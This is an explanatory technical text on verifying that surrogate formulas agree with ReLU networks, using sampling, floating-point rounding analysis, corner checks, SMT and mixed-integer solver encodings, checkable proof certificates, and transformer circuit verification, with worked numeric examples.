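A bisection search starts with two inputs that the network puts in different classes, such as (1, 0) and (1, 3). Each step tests the midpoint and keeps the half whose ends still have different labels. With x₀ fixed at 1, the midpoints have x₁ values of 1.5, 0.75, 1.125, 0.9375, 1.03125, 0.984375 and 1.0078125. At the seventh midpoint, the network outputs 0.004 and the surrogate outputs −0.016, so they predict different classes. A test on 1,000 random samples finds no such disagreement almost half the time.

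The same search between (−1, 0) and (−1, −3) would find nothing, because the two boundaries coincide for negative x₀. Repeating the search from many pairs of starting points, preferably in different linear pieces, is therefore worthwhile.

**Sampling every piece** helps catch errors confined to a small part of the input space. One way is to draw random inputs and record their activation patterns until every known pattern has a set number of samples. For pieces that random inputs rarely hit, one can use a linear program to find an interior point, then move from it in random directions while staying within the piece's inequalities.

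In the example, the formula and the network disagree in only one of the six pieces. That piece contains 8.4% of inputs, and the two disagree on 1 in 106 of them. Dividing the 1,000 samples equally among the pieces reduces the chance of missing the error from 45% to 20%.

If the surrogate is also affine on a piece, checking a few points is enough to show whether it equals the network on the whole piece. With two inputs, two affine functions that are equal at three points not on one line are equal everywhere. With d inputs, the check needs d + 1 points that don't all lie on one hyperplane. The argument requires exact arithmetic and covers only the pieces on the list.

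To get the overall disagreement rate from aimed samples, one has to multiply the rate in each piece by the share of inputs in that piece and add the results. Here that gives 8.4% × 1/106, or 0.079%, as before.

#### Inputs from outside the training data

Agreement can vary with the choice of inputs, even when the formula and network stay the same. In the example, the disagreement rate quadruples to 1 in 316 if both input numbers are always positive.

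Eshbaugh tested this with California house prices. He trained the network only on the middle 80% of the income range, then compared it with its linear surrogate there and in the two tails. The errors are root-mean-square errors against the true prices:

| income range | linearity score | network's error | surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
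| highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

For the lowest incomes, the surrogate no longer approximated the network well, although both predicted prices about as well as before. Eshbaugh concludes that the network is strongly nonlinear there. But part of the drop in R² may come from the network's outputs varying less at those incomes, which lowers R² even when the error is unchanged.

For the highest incomes, the surrogate matched the network as closely as it did in the middle range, but the network's error nearly doubled and the surrogate became the better predictor. A close match outside the training data therefore shows that the formula still describes the network, but not that either is accurate.

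A practical test set should deliberately include values beyond the training range, extreme values of several inputs at once, and combinations that do not appear in the data. It is best to report the results on these inputs separately, because a few hundred unusual inputs barely affect an average over many ordinary ones.

### When rounding causes the difference

Even an exact formula's output will often differ from the running network's in the last digits. Sometimes this is because the formula's weights are written as decimals that don't exactly match the stored values. The 32-bit number closest to 1.52 is 12,750,684/2²³, or about 1.51999998, so a formula that uses 1.52 describes a slightly different network. Using the stored fractions avoids this mismatch.

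Rounding during the calculation can still make the network disagree with the formula, even when both use the stored value of c. One such input is x₀ = 7, x₁ = 59,307,456/2²³ (about 7.0699997). In exact arithmetic, D is 2⁻²¹, or about 0.0000005, so the formula predicts position 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the product 7c falls exactly halfway between two representable numbers and rounds down, which makes the two hidden values equal and D zero. If the program breaks ties in favour of the first class, it returns position 0.

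On processors that multiply and add in one step, rounding only once, the same network gives the correct 2⁻²¹ for the same input. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the running network is therefore a different mathematical object from the one on paper. Parallel hardware may also add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so a network may give different outputs for the same input.

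Rounding can also break general properties. In exact arithmetic, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU, never falls as x rises. In an example from *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, its 32-bit version gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

Rounding can flip a label only if the logit difference D is no larger in magnitude than the combined rounding errors, which is rare for ordinary inputs. In the example network, D is within a millionth of zero for about 1 normal input in 3.5 million. A disagreement among 1,000 random samples therefore almost certainly comes from an error in the formula.

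To separate the two cases, one needs a tolerance. There are several ways to set it:

- Calculate a bound. For a sum of n products in 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error is at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values, in whatever order the hardware adds them. In a deeper network, the later weights multiply the errors from earlier layers.
- Compute intervals. The verification tool in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) rounds every operation in the most pessimistic direction, which gives two numbers with the exact result between them.
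- Run the network in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic on the test inputs and take a few times the largest difference. This is easy, but it is an estimate and not a guarantee.

The formula and the network match on a sample if the logit error is below a tolerance, which should grow with the size of the inputs. A label disagreement counts as rounding error only if the network's logit difference is also below the tolerance.

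An interval that contains the exact result may not contain the running network's output. Szász and colleagues used this difference to build networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. All the verification tools they tried failed to detect this behaviour. A comparison meant to cover the deployed network should therefore use the same hardware and software as the deployed system.

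### From agreement on data to equality everywhere

In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) call a surrogate "empirical" if it only has to agree with the original model on a finite set of inputs, and "faithful" if it has to give the same prediction at every input in the domain. LIME's local formulas and formulas from symbolic regression are empirical. The survey also describes intermediate requirements, such as equality on all plausible inputs, with a score used to define which inputs are plausible.

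For classifiers, a formula is faithful on a region if it has the same argmax as the network, and so predicts the same class, at every point there. The surrogate 2(x₀ − x₁) is faithful where x₀ is negative, although its logits are often wrong there. Over the whole plane, it can at best match the network on the sampled points, and only if none of them fall in the wedge where the two predict different classes.

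One method in the survey, by Emine and colleagues, shrinks a collection of decision trees that vote on the class. It first finds a smaller collection that agrees with the original on a short list of inputs. It then searches for an input on which the two disagree, adds it to the list, and shrinks the original again using the longer list. This repeats until no such input exists, at which point the smaller collection agrees with the original on every input.

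The same loop works for a formula and a ReLU network. In the example, the midpoint search would first add (1, 1.0078125) to the list, which rules out 2(x₀ − x₁) and every multiple of it. Random or aimed samples can provide many such counterexamples, but the loop can stop with a guarantee only if the search can prove that none are left.

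## Proving agreement over a whole range of inputs

There are two ways to prove that a formula and a network agree throughout a domain. The first is to compare them at the corners of their linear pieces. The second is to give both to a solver, a program that either finds an input on which they disagree or proves that none exists.

### Checking the corners

If the surrogate is also piecewise linear, both it and the network divide the inputs into pieces. Overlaying the two sets of pieces gives smaller cells on which both functions are affine, so the logit error is affine there too. Every point in a bounded convex cell is a weighted average of the cell's corners, and the error at that point is the same weighted average of the errors at the corners. The error inside a cell is therefore never larger than the largest error at its corners.

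Finding the largest error requires checking the kinks of both functions. Suppose the surrogate max(−0.8, |x| − 1) stands in for the network d(x) = |x| − 1 when x is between −2 and 2. The surrogate has kinks at −0.2 and 0.2, and the network has one at 0. The error is zero at the surrogate's kinks and at the endpoints, but it reaches its maximum of 0.2 at the network's kink.

The method works the same way with two inputs. Take ARC's ten-parameter classifier with the example weights u = v = 1, a = d = 0.5 and b = c = 1.5, and compare its logit difference D with the surrogate 2(x₀ − x₁) on the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The surrogate is a single affine map, so the cells are the network's six activation regions, cut off at the edge of the square:

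| cell | logit error | corners | error at the corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ ≥ 0, x₁ ≤ 0.5x₀ | 0.5x₀ − x₁ | (0, 0), (0, −1), (1, −1), (1, 0.5) | 0, 1, 1.5, 0 |
| x₀ ≥ 0, 0.5x₀ ≤ x₁ ≤ 1.5x₀ | 0 | (0, 0), (1, 0.5), (1, 1), (⅔, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| x₀ ≥ 0, x₁ ≥ 1.5x₀ | 1.5x₀ − x₁ | (0, 0), (⅔, 1), (0, 1) | 0, 0, −1 |
| x₀ ≤ 0, x₁ ≥ 0.5x₀ | 0.5x₀ − x₁ | (0, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −0.5) | 0, −1, −1.5, 0 |
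| x₀ ≤ 0, 1.5x₀ ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.5x₀ | 0 | (0, 0), (−1, −0.5), (−1, −1), (−⅔, −1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| x₀ ≤ 0, x₁ ≤ 1.5x₀ | 1.5x₀ − x₁ | (0, 0), (−⅔, −1), (0, −1) | 0, 0, 1 |

The largest error on the square is 1.5. It occurs at (1, −1), where the surrogate gives 4 and the network 2.5, and at (−1, 1), where they give −4 and −2.5. Checking eleven distinct corners is enough to prove that no point of the square has a larger error.

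The same corners show how to choose a better scale k for the surrogate k(x₀ − x₁). The worst error is smallest at k = 4/3, where it is ⅓. A smaller k increases the error at (1, 0.5), and a larger k increases it at (0, −1).

#### Proving that the labels agree

Two functions can have the same sign at every corner of a cell and still give different labels inside it. On the interval from 0 to 1, x − 0.3 and x − 0.6 are both negative at 0 and both positive at 1, but they have opposite signs between 0.3 and 0.6. Cutting every cell along the line where the surrogate is zero solves this. At every corner of each part, the network's logit difference must then be zero or have the surrogate's sign on that part. Zeros need some care because they are ties between the two labels.

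For 2(x₀ − x₁), the cut is the line x₀ = x₁, which passes only through the two middle cells, where the error is zero and the labels agree. In each of the other four cells, both functions are zero at the origin and share one sign at all the other corners, so they have that sign everywhere else in the cell. The labels therefore agree on the whole square.

Because both functions scale with their inputs, the labels also agree on the whole plane, but the bound of 1.5 holds only on this square.

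When c is raised from 1.5 to 1.52, as in the previous section, random samples can miss the disagreement between the surrogate and the network, but the corner check always finds it. At the corner (1, 1), the surrogate outputs 0 and the network outputs 0.02, so some nearby inputs must get different labels. For example, at (0.995, 1) the surrogate outputs −0.01 and the network outputs about +0.01.

#### Where corners are not enough

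Symbolic regression often returns curved formulas, and agreement at the corners doesn't prove that a curved formula matches the network elsewhere. For example, x² − 1 equals |x| − 1 at −1, 0 and 1 but not in between.

Another obstacle is the number of corners. A square has four, but a box with 55 inputs, the number in Knauth's lending network, has 2⁵⁵, or about 36 quadrillion. Solving two linear programs per cell, one for the largest error and one for the smallest, avoids listing the corners but still requires a complete list of cells.

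### Encoding the comparison for a solver

A solver doesn't need the list in advance. It searches for numbers that satisfy a set of conditions, which must describe the network, the surrogate, the domain and a disagreement between the two functions.

Satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, is a type of solver that accepts linear equations and inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". One ReLU, z = ReLU(s), becomes

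(s ≤ 0 and z = 0) or (s ≥ 0 and z = s)

With S as the surrogate's value, the example needs these conditions:

- p₁ = ReLU(x₀) and q₁ = ReLU(−x₀)
- p₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 0.5p₁ + 1.5q₁) and q₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5p₁ − 0.5q₁)
- D = q₂ − p₂ and S = 2x₀ − 2x₁
- −1 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1

The last condition is the disagreement. If a tie counts as position 0, the two functions predict different classes when

(D > 0 and S ≤ 0) or (D ≤ 0 and S > 0)

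To test for agreement within a tolerance ε, the condition is instead

S − D > ε or D − S > ε

The corner check shows that a correct solver must find no input that satisfies the label condition, and none that satisfies the tolerance condition with ε = 1.5. With ε = 1.4, it must find a solution, such as (1, −1). With more than two classes, the label condition becomes a longer "or" over the pairs of different classes that the surrogate and the network could predict.

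#### The mixed-integer version

Mixed-integer programming has no "or" and uses a variable δ that must be 0 or 1 instead. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proves that the following inequalities are equivalent to z = ReLU(s), provided that s always lies between the bounds l and u:

- z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s
- z ≤ uδ
- z ≤ s − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the second line forces z to be 0, and since z ≥ s, s ≤ 0. If δ = 1, the third line gives z ≤ s, and since z ≥ s, z = s.

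The proviso is easy to violate. For p₂ in the example, the weighted input s runs from −1.5 to 2.5 on the square. Setting u = 1 by mistake adds the condition s ≤ 1, because s can't exceed z and z can't exceed u. The search then skips (−1, 1), one of the two inputs with the largest error, without warning.

These solvers don't handle strict inequalities such as D > 0, but they can maximise a quantity instead. In the example, maximising D over all inputs with S ≤ 0 gives 0, so D is never positive where the surrogate predicts position 0. Maximising S over all inputs with D ≤ 0 also gives 0, so S is never positive there, which proves the other half of the label condition. In the network with c = 1.52, the maximum of D where S ≤ 0 is 0.02, at (1, 1).

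#### What "no such input" proves

If the solver correctly reports that no input satisfies the conditions, the two functions are certain to agree at every real-valued input in the domain. But the result covers only what the conditions describe, so if they contain a mistyped weight, the proof applies to a different network.

Contradictory conditions are worse, because nothing satisfies them and so every comparison seems to succeed. A simple safeguard is to delete the disagreement condition and rerun the solver, which should then find an input easily. Fixing the input at a few test points and comparing the solver's values with the network's catches many other mistakes.

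### Certificates that anyone can check

When the solver reports an input on which the formula and the network disagree, running both on that input shows whether the disagreement is real. A report that no such input exists can't be checked this way, so a bug or rounding error in the solver can go unnoticed.

Mixed-integer solvers usually calculate in floating point and allow small constraint violations. If a solver accepts δ = 0.00001 as zero and u = 1,000, a unit that should be off can output up to 0.01. This tolerance produces false disagreements, which are harmless because running both functions on the reported input exposes them. But rounding elsewhere may make the solver discard a branch that contains a real disagreement.

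Gokavarapu's remedy is to have the solver export a certificate, a short list of fractions that a much simpler program can check in exact arithmetic. Nobody then has to trust the solver, so it can be complicated and imprecise.

One type of certificate proves that an inequality follows from others. In the first cell of the example, the logit error is 0.5x₀ − x₁. The domain gives x₀ ≤ 1 and −x₁ ≤ 1. Half of the first inequality plus the second is

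0.5x₀ − x₁ ≤ 1.5

The certificate consists of the multipliers ½ and 1. To check it, a program confirms that neither multiplier is negative, that the left sides add up to the logit error, and that the right sides add up to no more than 1.5.

The other type, a Farkas certificate, proves that some inequalities can't all hold at once. Suppose a branch of the search assumes that the error in this cell is at least 1.6, or −0.5x₀ + x₁ ≤ −1.6. Adding this to the inequality above cancels both variables and leaves 0 ≤ −0.1. The multipliers are ½, 1 and 1. According to a standard theorem, every contradictory set of linear inequalities has such a certificate. Gokavarapu also shows that a certificate never needs more non-zero multipliers than the number of variables plus one. That number includes the variables for the hidden units, so certificates for large networks still aren't tiny.

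#### Certificates without splitting

A certificate can sometimes cover several activation patterns at once. In one of Gokavarapu's examples, z₁ = ReLU(x₁ − ¾) and z₂ = ReLU(x₂ − ¾), where x₁ and x₂ are between 0 and 1. The claim is that z₁ + z₂ never exceeds ½.

Each weighted input runs from −¾ to ¼. Over that range, ReLU never rises above the straight line between its endpoints, so z₁ ≤ ¼x₁ and z₂ ≤ ¼x₂. Adding these to one quarter of x₁ ≤ 1 and one quarter of x₂ ≤ 1 proves the claim. The proof uses four multipliers, one for each inequality, instead of checking the four on/off patterns separately.

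This shortcut can fail because the straight line lies above the real function between its endpoints. For example, the expression ReLU(ReLU(1 − 2x) + ReLU(x + y − 1) − 1), from the section on shortening formulas, is zero everywhere on the unit square. The straight-line upper bounds on the two inner units are 1 − x and ½(x + y), so the upper bound on the outer unit's weighted input is ½(y − x). This bound is ½ at (0, 1), so the shortcut can't prove that the outer unit is always off.

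Splitting the second inner unit into its off and on cases is enough to finish the proof. If the unit is off, the weighted input is at most (1 − x) − 1 = −x. If it is on, the weighted input is at most (1 − x) + (x + y − 1) − 1 = y − 1. Neither bound can be positive on the square.

#### One proof for the whole domain

A companion paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025), combines certificates from separate branches into a tree. Each fork divides the inputs or fixes the state of a unit, and each branch ends in a certificate. The tree proves the claim for the whole domain if the branches at every fork cover all cases.

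A contradiction found in one branch can also save work in others. In the XOR network, the first unit is off only if s ≤ 0 and the second is on only if s − 1 ≥ 0. Adding s ≤ 0 and −s ≤ −1 gives 0 ≤ −1, a contradiction. The solver can record that these two states never occur together and skip that combination in later branches.

Besides confirming the sums, the checker must derive the inequalities from the stored weights and make sure that no branch is missing. Otherwise, a valid certificate could belong to the wrong network.

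Strict inequalities also need care. A Farkas certificate in the first paper is meant to prove that z₁ + z₂ > ½ is impossible, but it only rules out z₁ + z₂ ≥ 7/12, leaving values between ½ and 7/12 unchecked. The direct proof that z₁ + z₂ ≤ ½ covers those values. Gokavarapu demonstrates the certificates in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification* only on networks of one or two units, and the companion paper outlines a protocol for testing the solver on standard benchmarks. The mathematics is sound and mostly well established, but these examples don't show how large the certificates become in practice.

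### When a surrogate stands between a circuit and its explanation

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain operations that linear conditions can't express exactly, such as softmax and products of two variables. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, gets around this with a small ReLU network as a surrogate. The object of study is a circuit, a part of the transformer that performs one task, and the explanation is a short program that is supposed to do the same thing. For the program to explain the transformer's decisions, three statements have to be true of every input in the domain:

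- the circuit makes the same decision as the transformer
- the surrogate makes the same decision as the circuit
- the program makes the same decision as the surrogate

The solver checks the third statement. In one experiment, the task was to choose between a single and a double closing quote. A candidate program agreed with every example in the dataset, but the solver found a three-token input on which it failed: an exclamation mark, a double quote and another exclamation mark. The circuit and the surrogate output a single quote, while the program output a double one. No other program of the permitted form matched them either. In a second experiment on counting brackets, the solver proved that the program and the surrogate agreed on the whole bounded domain.

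The second statement, that the surrogate matches the circuit, is the weakest part of the argument. On a finite domain, we can prove it by running both on every input and checking that their outputs agree. If the domain is too large for that and we only sample it, the solver's proof applies only to the surrogate, and our evidence for the claim about the circuit is statistical.

For the network with c = 1.52, a proof about a surrogate can lead to a false conclusion about the network. Suppose the surrogate is 2(x₀ − x₁) and the explanation is "pick the position of the smaller number". A solver can prove that the explanation matches the surrogate everywhere. If a sampled test then happens to find no disagreement between the surrogate and the network, someone could wrongly conclude that the network always picks the smaller number. Because this network is piecewise linear, a second solver query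 could prove or refute that the surrogate agrees with it over the whole input range. This may not be possible for a circuit with softmax.

#### Proofs about the circuit itself

Somani also encoded circuits directly. This required a transformer in which operations that were awkward to encode were replaced with others, such as leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. The transformer had about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. For closing quotes and for matching bracket types, the solver proved that the circuit agreed with the reference program on all 128 inputs of each task.

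Somani points out that running all 128 inputs proves the same thing as the solver. The solver is useful only when there are infinitely many cases to check. For example, it proved that the decision stays the same when every number in the circuit's final hidden layer shifts by any amount up to a fixed limit.

A revised version from July goes up to the size of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, but its proofs are about a modified model. Somani replaced part of the original model's attention, which determines the earlier tokens it draws on, with a symbolic rule and then adjusted some of the surrounding weights. The resulting quote circuit has three connections. The proofs cover 1,280 listed prompts and took 66.61 seconds.

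Working through the prompts took most of that time, 50.58 seconds, or about 0.04 seconds per prompt. For a given prompt, every leaky ReLU receives a known number, so its branch is known too, and the circuit reduces to exact arithmetic with fractions that requires no search. This avoids the hard part of the problem, but it provides no evidence that solvers can search a continuous range of inputs in a network of this size. The result also doesn't verify the original GPT-2, and Somani makes no claim about prompts outside the list.

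Both sets of proofs are about exact fractions exported from the model, not the floating-point program. Somani also ran the small circuits on all their inputs to catch differences between the program and its encoding.

### What exact checking costs

In the worst case, a solver has to consider every combination of states for the units that can be either active or inactive over the input range. *Revisiting Differential Verification* proves that finding a disagreement between two ReLU networks is NP-complete, whether that means different labels or output values that differ by more than a tolerance. A linear program can find the disagreement quickly given the right activation patterns, but finding those patterns is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

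The proof shows how ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 0 when all three are 0, and 1 otherwise, so it computes "q₁ or q₂ or q₃". A network made of such parts can test whether a list of true-or-false values meets a long set of conditions. Finding an input that passes then means solving the puzzle. The network's inputs don't have to be 0 or 1, so the proof adds a term for each input, ε − x + ReLU(2x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, this is positive only within ε of either end, which lets the network reject values in between.

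For ReLU networks, the search always ends because there are finitely many activation patterns. By contrast, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) show in *The Computational Complexity of Formal Reasoning for Encoder-Only Transformers* that no algorithm can decide, for every transformer in a common theoretical model, whether it accepts at least one input. They also identify more practical settings in which an algorithm can decide this.

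Reluplex, the first well-known solver built for ReLU networks, came out in 2017. Katz and colleagues used it to check aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. In 2018, a system called AI2 instead calculated outer bounds on the outputs without splitting every unit. Such methods handle larger networks but sometimes end without a result. Current solvers combine the two approaches and split units only where the bounds are too loose.

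Somani reports that a straightforward encoding of transformers, even the modified kind, is still intractable at the size of GPT-2. The main obstacles include the products of variables in attention, the number of branches and the length of the input.

For an ordinary ReLU network, the number of parameters is a poor predictor of how much computation the check takes, because units that can't change state within the domain need no splitting. If no unit can change state, a few linear programs are enough to compare the formula with the network, however large the network is. Dividing a large domain into smaller boxes often helps because fewer units can change state within each box, though the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of input dimensions.

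Knauth's original lending network has 30 hidden units and the shortened version has two, so comparing them involves at most 32 on/off choices, about a tenth as many as in the networks that Katz and colleagues checked. Maximising the difference between the two lending networks' outputs would give the largest error over all loans in the permitted range and the loan where it occurs.
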